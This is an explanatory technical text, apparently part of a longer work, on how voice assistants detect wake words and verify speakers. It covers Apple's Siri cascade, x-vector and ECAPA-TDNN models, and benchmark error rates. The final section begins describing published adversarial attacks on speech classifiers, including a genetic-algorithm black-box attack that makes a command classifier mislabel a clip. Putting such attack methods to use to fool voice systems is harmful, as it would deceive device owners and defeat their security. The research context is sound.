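The first versions with an always-on processor used two networks. The small one had five hidden layers of 32 units. When its score passed a threshold, it woke the main processor, which analysed the sound again with a network of five layers of 192 units. The small network has 4 × 32² = 4,096 weights between its hidden layers, and the large one has 147,456, 36 times as many. The first threshold can be low, because a false alarm at this stage uses some battery power but does not start Siri. The Apple Watch, with its much smaller battery, used a single network of intermediate size and ran it only after the wearer raised their wrist.

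If the sound also matched the owner's voice, the phone sent it to Apple's server, where the main speech recogniser transcribed it. If the transcript began with something like "Hey Seriously", the server sent the phone a signal to go back to sleep.

A genuine request has to pass every check. If three checks each accept 98% of genuine requests and their errors are independent, about 94% get through. In practice the errors probably overlap, since a mumbled phrase is hard for every model to recognize. False alarms probably overlap too. A second model that rejects 99% of random noise may reject far fewer of the sounds the first model wrongly accepted, because those sounds already resemble the phrase.

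Apple also varied the threshold over time. A score just below the threshold might mean that the phone had missed a real request, so the detector became more sensitive for a few seconds in case the user repeated the phrase. Apple found that this made the feature much easier to use without adding many false activations, because the sensitive periods were short.

### False activations per hour

Apple measures false activations per hour of sound, but missed activations as a share of attempts. Because their units differ, these rates do not give the trigger an equal error rate. Raising the threshold still reduces false activations and increases missed ones.

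Suppose a detector labels a window of sound eight times a second and is right about 99.99% of windows without the phrase. A day has 691,200 windows, so the detector wrongly flags about 69 of them. A sound that resembles the phrase usually spans several windows. If each such sound causes three false detections in a row, and the software counts them as one event, the phone wakes up by mistake about 23 times a day. To limit false activations to one a week, the detector could be wrong about only one window in 1.6 million. A second model that rejected 99% of the false events would reduce them to about one every four days, so a cascade is useful even when its first model is very accurate.

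In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran such a test on a public wake-word dataset. They built a detector from a pretrained speech-to-text model and applied it to a 1.5-second window every 0.1 seconds. Consecutive windows above the threshold counted as one detection, and a new one could begin only after the score had dropped and a second had passed since the last detection. The detector produced 0.47 false alarms an hour, or about 11 a day, on a continuous stream of other speech, and missed 4.5% of genuine wake phrases. A compressed version produced 0.26 false alarms an hour but missed 6.7% of the phrases.

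Apple wanted to estimate rates as low as one false activation a week, so its test set contained thousands of hours of podcasts, requests to Siri made without "Hey Siri", and other recordings. Missed activations are hard to count because a phone does not keep the attempts it failed to detect, so a test built from its own recordings would leave them out. Apple therefore recorded people saying the phrase in kitchens, cars, bedrooms and restaurants, and sampled sounds that scored just below the threshold on its development staff's devices.

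### Comparing the voice with the owner's

The trigger alone responds to anyone who says "Hey Siri". Apple added speaker verification to make the phone respond mainly to its owner. In the 2018 version, the owner enrolls by saying "Hey Siri" five times, twice with more words after it. A separate network turns each "Hey Siri" into a speaker embedding of 100 numbers, and the phone stores the five embeddings as the owner's profile.

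When the trigger fires, the phone computes an embedding v for the new voice and compares it with the K embeddings u₁ to u_K in the profile:

score = (1/K) · Σ cos(v, uₖ)

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. If the average passes a threshold, Siri starts. The phone then adds the new embedding to the profile, unless the profile already holds 40. People usually enroll somewhere quiet, and the later additions also cover noisy rooms and hoarse morning voices.

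Apple acknowledges that if the phone accepts another person's voice, that voice also enters the profile. An early mistake matters most, because one wrong embedding added to the original five makes up a sixth of the average. With enough mistakes, the phone may begin to accept strangers or reject its owner.

The 2018 article compares three ways of computing the embedding. The equal error rate measures only the voice comparison, which was tested on 200 users. The other columns measure the complete feature, which was tested on 2,800 hours of audio without the phrase and on genuine phrases from 150 users.

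| Method (Apple, 2018) | Equal error rate, voice only | False activations | Missed requests | Other people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear transform | 8.0% | 2 a month | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Small neural network | 5.3% | 1 a month | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Larger neural network | 4.3% | 1 a month | 5.2% | 3.2% |

The false activation rates are based on very few events. If a month means about 730 hours of sound, 2,800 hours is just under four months, so two a month versus one a month means roughly eight events versus four, a difference that chance could easily produce. The improvement in the other two columns is more convincing. Even so, with the best network the phone failed to respond to its owner about once in 19 attempts and responded to somebody else about once in 31 (3.2%). The 3.2% covers only ordinary users, not imitators or recordings of the owner.

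Apple's task is easier than general speaker recognition because everyone says the same phrase. *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords Leveraging Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user choose any keyword and enroll with a single recording of other words. It multiplies the probability that the word is right by the probability that the voice is right. If it added them, a very clear keyword could make up for the wrong voice. When the threshold was set to accept 1% of the attempts it should have rejected, the system rejected 49.8% of valid attempts on Speech Commands and 33.1% on a dataset with longer phrases. The difference suggests that a one-second word contains little evidence of who said it.

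A shared device may have no single owner to enroll. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) instead uses the voice that spoke the wake word as the reference for the command that follows. This can stop a bystander from interrupting, but it cannot keep out a stranger who says the wake word first.

### The design since 2018

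Apple published its fullest later account of the detector in 2023, when iOS 17 let people say just "Siri". The shorter phrase is harder to detect because "seriously" and "cereal" sound similar, and because people mention Siri in conversation without wanting it to respond. Apple kept the cascade but replaced or added to most of its parts (Apple, 2023).

The always-on network now has 23 outputs, three for each of seven speech sounds, one for silence and one for background, and stores each weight in only 4 bits. Apple previously trained it to label individual frames, although the product depends on the score for the whole phrase. In *Optimize what matters*, Shrivastava, Kundu and colleagues (2020) trained it on that final score instead, which cut missed genuine phrases by over 70% at the same level of false triggers. The larger model on the main processor reads the whole candidate segment at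 once and is trained partly to tell the trigger phrase from phrases that sound like it.

The phone now checks the speaker's voice twice. The first check uses only the trigger phrase, so the phone can quickly decide whether to continue. The second is more reliable because it also uses the request that follows.

Three more filters then check for signs that nobody was talking to the device. The first uses a speech recogniser's possible transcripts. A clear request usually has one likely transcript, while noise or a distant conversation has many. The second uses only the sound, because a recogniser trained on many requests to Siri may transcribe the trigger word when nobody said it. The third examines the text and can reject a sentence that merely mentions Siri. On recent devices, all of this runs on the device and no longer depends on Apple's server.

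Apple's research papers give some idea of how well such filters can work. *Knowledge Transfer for Efficient On-device False Trigger Mitigation* (Dighe, Marchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that removed 87% of false triggers while keeping 99% of genuine ones. *Streaming Transformer for Hardware Efficient Voice Trigger Detection and False Trigger Mitigation* (Garg, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes one that removed 95% after one more second of sound. These figures are for individual models, and the 2023 article gives no error rates for the complete system.

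A more recent experiment combines several of these tasks in one model. *SELMA* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2025) adapts a large language model with an audio encoder to transcribe speech, detect the trigger and judge whether the speaker is addressing the assistant. Its equal error rate for the trigger was 0.12%, compared with 0.33% for an earlier Apple model that uses sound alone. The test used separate recordings averaging 1.4 seconds, so both types of error are proportions and an equal error rate can be calculated, but that rate cannot be converted into false activations per hour. With about 8 billion parameters, the model is far too large to run all day on a low-power processor.

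In September 2026, Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, was available only on newer devices (Christoffel, 2026, *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*). Apple describes the assistant as rebuilt from the ground up, but has said much more about what it does after activation than about how it detects the wake phrase. It is unclear whether it still uses the 2023 detector.

### What the laboratory classifiers lack

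The Speech Commands classifiers correspond at most to the first stage of Apple's design. They have no second model to check their answers, no stored voice to compare with the speaker's, and no way to tell whether someone is addressing the device. An attack that changes the label of one clip therefore has to fool only one model, while a false "Hey Siri" has to pass several that differ in size, training and the part of the audio they examine.

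Running a clip classifier continuously also takes a lot of computation. In *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device*, engineers at Samsung added half a second of silence to each end of the Speech Commands test clips. A network that ran once a second was only 49.8% accurate, because the word was often split between two windows. Running it eight times a second raised accuracy to 97.1% but multiplied the computation by eight, to 59.4 million processor cycles a second, which is about 30% of the available time on their 196 MHz chip.

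Most of that work is repeated, because each window shares seven-eighths of its sound with the one before. The engineers therefore stored the results of each convolution and computed only the part that depended on new sound, which reduced the computation to 16.8 million cycles. Each pooling layer also halves the number of time steps, so the first block of the network has to run at every step, but the second needs to run only at every other step and the third at every fourth. Skipping the unneeded steps reduced the total to 11.4 million cycles, or about 6% of the chip's time, with the same accuracy and no retraining.

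A keyword detector that needs little compute can still raise many false alarms. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, tested BC-ResNet-8 for spoken commands to a drone. When they trained it on clean speech, it recognised 98% of clean words but labelled every clip of pure rotor noise as a word. Training with noise from another drone reduced this to about one false alarm an hour on continuous rotor noise. The same detector fired 27 times an hour on recordings with other sounds, such as alarms and footsteps, and 143 times an hour when a loudspeaker played speech nearby. Some of that speech contained real command words, so not all of the 143 were mistakes. Adding more sounds and non-command words to the training data roughly halved both rates. Lin and colleagues concluded that the drone needed a wake word.

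Lin and colleagues also found that a detector with higher clip accuracy can miss more commands at the same false alarm rate. Subtracting the mean from the features, a common step before classification, raised average accuracy on noisy clips from 81.2% to 83.5%. But at the same threshold, it also raised false alarms on continuous rotor noise from 0.8 to 8.2 an hour, probably because it removes the difference in loudness between a faint word and no word. When each detector's threshold was set to allow one false alarm an hour, and the commands were as loud as the rotors, the detector with mean subtraction caught 74.9% of the commands and the one without it caught 84.2%.

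## The x-vector speaker recogniser and its successors

Older speaker recognisers described speech with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the typical sounds of many voices as overlapping bell curves. From about 2011, most systems condensed how a recording differed from that model into a few hundred numbers, called an i-vector.

In *X-vectors*, Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018) computed the numbers with a neural network instead. An x-vector system accepts any words and recordings of any length, whereas Apple's phones compare recordings of one fixed phrase. Snyder and colleagues released their code and a trained model, so other researchers could easily build on the system or, as in *AdvPulse*, attack it.

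### From frames to one vector

The x-vector network receives 24 mel filter values for each 25-millisecond frame. The software subtracts each value's average over a window of up to three seconds and drops frames with too little energy to be speech. Snyder and colleagues used MFCCs only in the i-vector systems they compared with the x-vector network.

Five time-delay layers then process the frames. A time-delay layer is a one-dimensional convolution that combines inputs from several moments around a time t. The first layer takes five neighbouring frames, or 120 numbers, and outputs 512. The second takes the first layer's outputs at t − 2, t and t + 2, which together cover nine frames. The third reaches three frames further in each direction, covering 15 frames, or about 165 milliseconds if a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds. The fourth and fifth add no context.

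| Layer | Covers | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frame layer 1 | 5 frames | 120 × 512 = 61,440 |
| Frame layer 2 | 9 frames | 1,536 × 512 = 786,432 |
| Frame layer 3 | 15 frames | 1,536 × 512 = 786,432 |
| Frame layer 4 | 15 frames | 512 × 512 = 262,144 |
| Frame layer 5 | 15 frames | 512 × 1,500 = 768,000 |
| Statistics pooling | whole recording | 0 |
| Segment layer 6 | whole recording | 3,000 × 512 = 1,536,000 |
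| Total | | 4,200,448 |

At this point the network has 1,500 numbers for every frame, so a longer recording produces more numbers. Statistics pooling removes that dependence. For each of the 1,500 outputs, it computes the mean and the standard deviation over all T frames:

μ = (1/T) · Σ hₜ and σ = √[(1/T) · Σ (hₜ − μ)²]

If one output is 1, 3, 1, 3 over four frames, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. An output that stays at 2 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0, so including the standard deviation distinguishes a varying sound from a steady one. The means and standard deviations of all the outputs always total 3,000 numbers, whether the recording lasts three seconds or sixty. Okabe, Koshinaka and Shinoda (2018) pointed out in *Attentive Statistics Pooling for Deep Speaker Embedding* that Snyder and colleagues had not yet reported whether including the standard deviation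 improved accuracy.

Pooling also discards the order of the frames, so the network keeps the order of sounds only within the 165 milliseconds that each frame output covers. This suits a system that should ignore the words. Pooling weights every frame equally, so half a second of noise shifts the averages much more in a two-second recording than in a ten-second one. Segment layer 6 then reduces the 3,000 numbers to 512, which form the x-vector.

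### Training on speaker labels

During training the network has two more layers, and the last has one output for each training speaker. Snyder and colleagues trained it on roughly 7,000 speakers, mostly from telephone calls in English, to identify the speaker from chunks of speech that averaged about three seconds. Google's command classifier is trained the same way, but to identify words instead of speakers.

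Google's classifier keeps its labels because the product uses them, but an x-vector system doesn't need the names of its training speakers because it will be used on other people. Snyder and colleagues therefore removed the last two layers after training. The output layer alone would have had about 3.6 million weights, almost as many as the whole network they kept. They expected that measurements good enough to separate 7,000 voices would also separate new ones.

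Training the x-vector network requires only recordings labelled by speaker. The stronger of the two i-vector systems in the comparison also needed a speech recogniser trained on transcribed speech. To get more out of their labelled recordings, Snyder and colleagues added two copies of the training set, altered with background voices, music, noise or simulated room echo. In a further experiment they added VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from celebrity videos. The table gives equal error rates (EERs) for x-vectors and for the i-vector system that did not need transcripts. "Video" is Speakers in the Wild, a test set of English speech from videos.

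| Training data | i-vector, video | x-vector, video | i-vector, Cantonese calls | x-vector, Cantonese calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 9.29% | 9.40% | 9.23% | 8.00% |
| With altered copies | 8.04% | 6.00% | 8.95% | 5.86% |
| With VoxCeleb as well | 7.45% | 4.16% | 9.23% | 5.71% |

When trained on only the original recordings, the neural network was no better than the i-vector on video speech. Adding altered copies of the recordings to the training data cut the network's error by 36% and the i-vector's by 13%. The network probably gained more because it learned from the speaker labels that a voice with music behind it was still the same person. The i-vector extractor is trained without labels, so it can't use them to learn which differences to ignore.

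The Cantonese results also make the system look more accurate than the full test would have. Cantonese was one of two languages in that evaluation, which the US standards institute NIST ran in 2016. For the released model, the *NIST SRE 2016 Xvector Recipe* (2017) lists error rates of 4.89% on Cantonese, 12.29% on Tagalog and 8.57% on both together.

### Enrollment, cosine scoring and three tasks

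For each enrolled person, an x-vector system can store one embedding or the average of several. Two recordings of one person almost never give identical embeddings, as *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) explains, so the system needs a similarity score.

The simplest is the cosine similarity, which Apple's phones also used. For the enrolled embedding e and the new embedding v, it is

cos(e, v) = (e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + … + eₙvₙ) / (|e| · |v|)

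Here |e| is the length of e, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. This step requires no training.

Suppose embeddings have only three numbers and three people have enrolled: Anna with (2, 1, 2), Ben with (2, −2, 1) and Carla with (−1, 2, 2). Each vector has length 3. A new recording gives (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Its score against Anna is (6 + 0 + 8) / (3 × 5) = 0.93. A stranger's recording gives (3, 4, 0).

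| Enrolled person | Score for (3, 0, 4) | Score for (3, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Carla | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In verification, the system uses a single cell of the table. With a threshold of 0.70, it accepts the first speaker as Anna but would reject the same speaker's claim to be Ben. In closed-set identification, it picks the highest score in the column, so it names Anna both times, although the second speaker is a stranger. Open-set identification also picks the highest score but then applies the threshold, so it answers "none of these" for the stranger, who scores 0.67. All three tasks use the same network and embeddings, so an attacker who can push an embedding towards Anna's threatens all of them, but to different degrees. A score of 0.68 would make a closed-set system name Anna if nobody else scored higher, but it would fall below the threshold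 in the other two tasks.

A model that verifies speakers well may still perform poorly when searching a large collection. In *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026), a model with an EER of 0.35% on celebrity speech searched about 135,000 YouTube recordings, and on average 74% of the top results came from the right speaker. Part of the difference arose because the YouTube recordings were harder. Borodin and colleagues also describe embeddings that lie close to many unrelated voices and so turn up in many searches. In a pairwise test, such an embedding causes only a few errors among thousands of trials.

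### PLDA as a likelihood ratio

Snyder and colleagues didn't use cosine similarity. They first reduced their x-vectors to 150 numbers and then compared them with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which describes each embedding as a sum:

embedding = average of all speakers + speaker part + recording part

The speaker part is the same in all of a person's recordings. The recording part changes with the microphone, the room and the state of the voice. PLDA estimates from labelled recordings how much each part varies. It then compares two explanations for a pair of embeddings, which *Non-Contrastive Self-supervised Learning for Utterance-Level Information Extraction from Speech* (2022) sets out as one shared speaker part or two separate ones:

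score = log [p(e, v | same speaker) / p(e, v | different speakers)]

A score of 0 means that both explanations fit equally well. If the speakers differ, the two embeddings are independent, so their joint probability is p(e) · p(v).

As an example, an embedding could be a single number with an average of 0, a variance of 4 between speakers and a variance of 1 between recordings of the same speaker. If two recordings both give 0, that result is 1.7 times as probable for one speaker as for two different speakers. If both give 4, it is 6.9 times as probable. Agreement on 4 is stronger evidence because fewer people have values near 4 than near 0. If one recording gives 4 and the other 0, the result is about ten times as probable for two different speakers as for one. Cosine similarity does not account for how common each value is.

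### What ECAPA-TDNN changed

Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020) kept the general plan of the x-vector system in *ECAPA-TDNN* but rebuilt most of its parts. TDNN stands for time-delay neural network. ECAPA refers to channel attention (a channel is one of a layer's outputs over time) and to how the network passes on and combines information from its layers.

The first kind of channel attention adjusts the strength of each channel to suit the recording. Each main block of the network averages every channel over the recording, passes the averages through two small layers to get one factor per channel, and multiplies each channel by its factor. If a hum makes some channels unreliable, the block can scale them down for that recording.

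The second kind changes the pooling. In the x-vector system all frames count equally, while ECAPA-TDNN computes a weight α for every channel at every frame and uses a weighted mean:

μ_c = Σ α_{c,t} · h_{c,t}, where the weights of each channel add up to 1 over time.

Suppose a channel responds to a nasal sound and gives 4, 0, 0, 0 over four frames. The plain mean is 1. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 2.8, so the one informative frame counts for more. Another channel can give more weight to different frames, since a speaker's "s" and "n" occur at different times. The standard deviation is weighted in the same way.

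ECAPA-TDNN also pools information from more layers than the x-vector system, which pools only the output of its last frame layer and so loses anything from earlier layers that later ones don't pass on. *Neighborhood Attention Transformer with Progressive Channel Fusion for Speaker Verification* (2024) describes how ECAPA-TDNN joins the outputs of its three main blocks before pooling, on the theory that simpler patterns from the early blocks also help to identify a speaker.

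The last major change is the training loss, which *MACCIF-TDNN* (2021) identifies as additive angular margin softmax (AAM-softmax). Each training speaker has a direction in the embedding space, and the network scores a speaker by the cosine of the angle θ between that direction and the embedding. For the correct speaker only, the loss adds a margin m to the angle, replacing cos θ with cos(θ + m), so the embedding is scored as if it were further from that speaker's direction than it is.

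A typical margin m is 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees. If an embedding is 40 degrees from its own speaker and 50 degrees from the only other one, ordinary softmax with the usual scale factor of 32 gives the right speaker a probability of 98%, so training has little left to correct. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as 51.5, the probability drops to 35%, and training keeps pulling the embedding towards its speaker. The margin is used only during training.

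In *Scoring of Large-Margin Embeddings for Speaker Verification*, Wang, Lee and Liu (2022) tested how this affects scoring. They trained both systems on VoxCeleb2, a larger collection of celebrity speech, and measured EERs on VoxCeleb1-O, the standard VoxCeleb test.

| Model | Cosine | PLDA |
|---|---|---|
| x-vector, no margin | 6.86% | 3.23% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, with margin | 1.28% | 1.91% |

Most dimensions of the x-vector varied more between recordings of one person than between different people. PLDA corrects for this, which is why it halved the error. In ECAPA-TDNN, the margin had already pulled each person's recordings together, and the standard form of PLDA made the results worse. A restricted form that treats the recording part of each dimension separately brought the error down to 1.18%. Most recent systems use plain cosine similarity, perhaps with a correction afterwards.

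### The best results on VoxCeleb

VoxCeleb1 contains 1,251 speakers and VoxCeleb2 another 5,994. Researchers usually train on VoxCeleb2 and test on VoxCeleb1-O, a list of 37,611 pairs of recordings. For each pair, or trial, the system must decide whether the same person is speaking in both recordings.

The EER is the error rate for both same-speaker and different-speaker trials, so the number of wrong trials is the EER times 37,611, however many of each kind the list contains.

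| Model | Parameters | Speaker training data | EER | Wrong trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN (2020) | 14.7 million | VoxCeleb2 | 0.87% | 327 |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 (October 2025) | 586 million | VoxCeleb2 and VoxBlink2 | 0.12% | 45 |
| ReDimNet2 (March 2026) | 12.3 million | VoxCeleb2 | 0.29% | 109 |
| ReDimNet2+ (September 2026), 4-second clips | 12.3 million | seven collections | 0.35% | 132 |

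The 0.12% comes from Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation Guided Structured Pruning*. They started with w2v-BERT 2.0, which had already been trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech in 143 languages, partly by predicting hidden sections. They attached a small adapter to each of its layers, joined the results, pooled them with attention and reduced them to an embedding of 256 numbers. ECAPA-TDNN also pools many layers at once. Li, Cheng and Li then trained the whole system to tell speakers apart, and finished with longer clips and a larger margin.

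The model is far too large for a phone, but a much smaller version comes close to its accuracy. Li, Cheng and Li removed 80% of w2v-BERT's parameters and trained the smaller network to imitate the full one. The smaller network's EER was 0.18%, compared with 0.14% for the full network before the final score correction.

*ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses a compact network. The network alternates between two arrangements of the same numbers. One is a grid of time and frequency with several channels, and the other is a single long column for each moment. With 16 channels and 72 frequencies, the column has 1,152 entries, which the network can later rearrange into 32 channels and 36 frequencies without losing any. ReDimNet2 also shortens the time axis partway through, which saves enough computation to allow more channels.

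ReDimNet2+ has the same architecture as ReDimNet2. Borodin and colleagues retrained it on seven collections with 63,934 speakers and about 8,675 hours of speech, and passed some recordings through audio codecs such as MP3 and telephone formats. They also built a stress test with 26 degraded versions of the VoxCeleb1-O recordings. The EER on this test fell from 7.2% for the public ReDimNet2 model to 2.0%, so the extra training reduced errors on degraded recordings even though the headline figure looks no better than ReDimNet2's.

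The leading models' results now differ by only a few dozen trials. If the trials were independent, chance alone would put the 45 errors between about 32 and 58, or 0.09% to 0.15%. They are not independent, because the list uses each of its 4,708 recordings about 16 times on average, so one noisy or mislabelled clip can cause several errors. Results also vary randomly between training runs. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov report 0.29% for their best model, but the average over several runs was 0.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points.

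Differences between systems are easier to see on VoxCeleb1-H, a list of 550,894 harder pairs. w2v-BERT has an equal error rate (EER) of 0.55% on this list, or about 3,000 wrong decisions, and ReDimNet2 has an EER of 0.99%.

### Why one model has several error rates

Training data explains some of the disagreement between papers. Li, Cheng and Li's best version with VoxCeleb2 as the only speaker data had an EER of 0.18%, and adding VoxBlink2, a large collection of YouTube speech, reduced this to 0.14%. But Yakovlev and Okhotnikov list 0.38% for w2v-BERT with VoxCeleb2 alone, and they don't explain the difference from 0.18%. Their own much smaller network had an EER of 0.29% with the same training data, which is better than the 0.38% they list for w2v-BERT but worse than Li, Cheng and Li's 0.18%.

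The scoring method can change the result even when the network stays the same. Besides choosing between cosine and PLDA, many teams normalise scores by comparing both recordings with a few hundred other speakers. Suppose a pair scores 0.6, and the enrolled voice scores 0.2 on average against the other speakers it most resembles, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The normalised score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 4. For a more ordinary voice that averages 0.4 with the same standard deviation, a score of 0.6 normalises to only 2. Calibration, a further correction, accounts for the length and noise of each recording. Together, the two steps lowered w2v-BERT's error rate from 0.14% to 0.12%, a difference of about eight trials.

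Clip length also affects the error rate, but its effect is hard to isolate. ReDimNet2's 0.29% is for whole recordings. When Borodin and colleagues tested the public version of the model on random four-second windows, they measured 1.60%, but they say they can't tell how much of the increase is due to the shorter clips. Another network, CAM++, had an EER of 0.79% in the same four-second test, and Yakovlev and Okhotnikov give 0.71% for it on whole recordings. Because the difference for CAM++ is so small, something other than length probably contributed to ReDimNet2's fivefold increase. Further training of the public ReDimNet2 model on six-second clips, with a larger margin, reduced its EER to 0.44% in the four-second test.

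### Changing the language

A person's voice changes somewhat from one language to another, and most training data is in English. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to measure the effect. The organisers selected Common Voice volunteers who had recorded themselves in more than one language. The training and development sets cover 40 languages, and the test set has 2,200 speakers and 38 new languages.

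Farhadipour and colleagues supplied a baseline system, a network trained on VoxBlink2 and VoxCeleb2 and then on TidyVoice's own training set. Its EER on the development set was 3.07%. They broke the result down by language:

| The same person's two recordings | Two different people's recordings | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | Different languages | 0.88% |
| Different languages | Different languages | 1.79% |
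| Same language | Same language | 2.97% |
| Different languages | Same language | 5.19% |

A system could do well in the easiest condition by recognising the language and ignoring the voice. In the hardest condition, this method always gives the wrong answer, and the baseline's error is almost six times as high. The baseline's output evidently depends on the language as well as the speaker.

The threshold behind an EER is also chosen after the test, using the correct answers, but a bank has to set its threshold in advance. If people score lower against their own enrollment when they switch languages, a threshold that works for monolingual customers will reject bilingual customers more often. The separate EERs in the table do not show how much more often.

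On the final test, the baseline's EER rose to 9.06% on one list of trials and to 11.59% on a second, where both recordings were in languages not in the training data. The same kind of network, trained on the same two large collections, had scored 0.42% on VoxCeleb1-O. In the official results from the TidyVoice Challenge (2026), the best of 42 teams reached 1.39% and 1.95% on the two lists.

w2v-BERT, with its 143 languages, might seem immune. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge*, tried it before any training on TidyVoice and measured 2.74% on the development set. At a similar stage of training, the model had an EER of 0.23% on VoxCeleb1-O. They then trained it on TidyVoice with a second objective that penalises embeddings from which a classifier can guess the language. The final system, with calibrated scores,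 achieved 0.89% in development, but 2.46% and 4.45% on the two test lists. The penalty may have helped only with familiar languages. On the list of new languages, a simpler version without it did slightly better, at 4.34%, but that version also had different training data.

Li, Miao and colleagues also cloned the training speakers' voices with a speech synthesiser. A model fine-tuned only on cloned speech had an equal error rate of 1.02% on the development set, close to the 0.95% from real recordings. In a plot of one speaker's embeddings, the clones lay very near the real recordings in the same language. A speaker recogniser of this kind measures whose voice a recording resembles and does not separately test whether a person produced it.

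Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, did not change the baseline network but edited its embeddings. For each person recorded in two languages, Hosseini-Kivanani subtracted the average embedding in one language from the average in the other. These differences were used to find the 30 directions in which language moved embeddings most, which were then removed from the 256-dimensional embeddings. With normalised scores, the development EER fell from 2.70% to 2.18%, an improvement of 19%. On the final test it fell from 8.92% to 8.40%, an improvement of only 6%, and the entry came 28th. The development figure was probably too optimistic because the directions came from the development recordings. Removing them also cannot fully solve the problem, since the final test gave an EER of 6.77% even in the easiest language condition, so something about the new languages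 or recordings makes all the trials harder.

A lower EER can also hide worse performance at a strict threshold. TidyVoice's secondary measure assumes that only 1% of attempts come from the true speaker. After scaling, the cost is

cost = P(false rejection) + 99 · P(false acceptance)

at the best possible threshold. A system that rejected everyone would have a cost of 1. The baseline's cost was 0.82 in development, barely better, despite an EER of 3.07%. Deleting the language directions lowered the EER but raised the cost from 0.64 to 0.73. Score correction had a similar side effect for w2v-BERT on VoxCeleb1-O, where the reported detection cost rose from 0.020 to 0.025 while the EER improved to its record 0.12%.

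When the languages of both recordings are known, a system can adjust for them. *AMECxSV* combines the baseline's score with information such as language match and clip length, which reduced the EER from 3.15% to 2.42% on a held-out part of the development data. The choice of network also matters. Buitrago and Hernando (2026) compared four architectures under controlled conditions in *Towards Language-Agnostic Speaker Verification* and found substantial differences in how well they carried over between languages.

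### Telephone speech and short recordings

Traditional telephone audio is sampled at only 8 kHz, and compression distorts it further. NIST's 2024 evaluation, SRE24, combined telephone calls with sound from videos. The speakers used Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. Enrollment recordings lasted 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and test recordings could be as short as about five seconds.

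Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) report in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* that individual networks trained only on the data NIST supplied, mostly telephone speech, had EERs of 10.2% to 14.4%. The smaller ReDimNet that preceded ReDimNet2 had an EER of 14.3%, no better than the simplest conventional network in the comparison, although its design had achieved the best results on VoxCeleb. A larger version did even worse during development. XLS-R, which, like w2v-BERT, was trained on a huge amount of unlabelled multilingual speech, had an EER of 11.7%.

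Training on more speakers helped more than using a newer design. Barahona and colleagues trained a conventional network on VoxBlink2, which has 111,284 speakers, after reducing the recordings to 8 kHz and passing half of them through a mobile-phone codec. They then fine-tuned it on real telephone calls. The EER on SRE24 fell to 7.6%. Before fine-tuning, the network's EER on VoxCeleb1-O was 2.4%, several times higher than that of similar networks trained on full-quality sound. Training on both the original and the telephone-quality versions gave 1.7% on VoxCeleb1-O and 7.5% on SRE24, so adapting to telephone speech did not have to reduce accuracy elsewhere as much.

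Fine-tuning on longer clips lowered the EER on SRE24, from 8.5% with six-second clips to 7.6% with ten-second clips and 6.5% with 40-second clips. Barahona and colleagues had expected short test recordings to be a major difficulty, yet the longest training clips worked best. Even 6.5% is more than 50 times w2v-BERT's EER on VoxCeleb1-O. SRE24 differs in language, channel and clip length, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the increase.

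The ranking of the models can also change with the recordings. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov list an EER of 0.44% on VoxCeleb1-O for ECAPA2, a successor to ECAPA-TDNN, which is about half the original's error. But ECAPA2 did worse than ECAPA-TDNN, at 13.3% against 5.3%, on VOiCES, a test set of speech replayed in furnished rooms and recorded with distant microphones. ReDimNet2 did best on VOiCES, at 3.1%, more than ten times its error on VoxCeleb1-O.

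## SirenAttack: the same models tested on both tasks

Attacks on command recognition and speaker recognition began as separate lines of research. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) presented an attack on a command classifier in the same month that another group published one on speaker verification. A year later, SirenAttack used one method against both tasks.

### A black-box attack on the command classifier

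Alzantot and colleagues tested Google's command classifier, which labelled 90% of ordinary clips correctly. In their black-box attack, the attacker can see the probability of every label. The attacker looks for a clip that people still hear as "yes" but the network labels as "no".

Alzantot and colleagues searched for such clips with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with many copies of a clip, each with different random noise. Each round combines pairs of copies, favoring those that give the target word a higher probability, and adds small random changes. The search ends when the target word has the highest probability, or after 500 rounds. It is practical to calculate how each sample affects the output through MFCCs, because every step of the MFCC formula has a derivative wherever there is some sound energy. Alzantot and colleagues thought it was impractical,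 which is partly why they chose a genetic algorithm.

The noise could alter only the lower eight bits of each 16-bit sample, a change of less than 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1. It might still be noticeable in a quiet clip, and Alzantot and colleagues did not report how loud it was relative to the speech.

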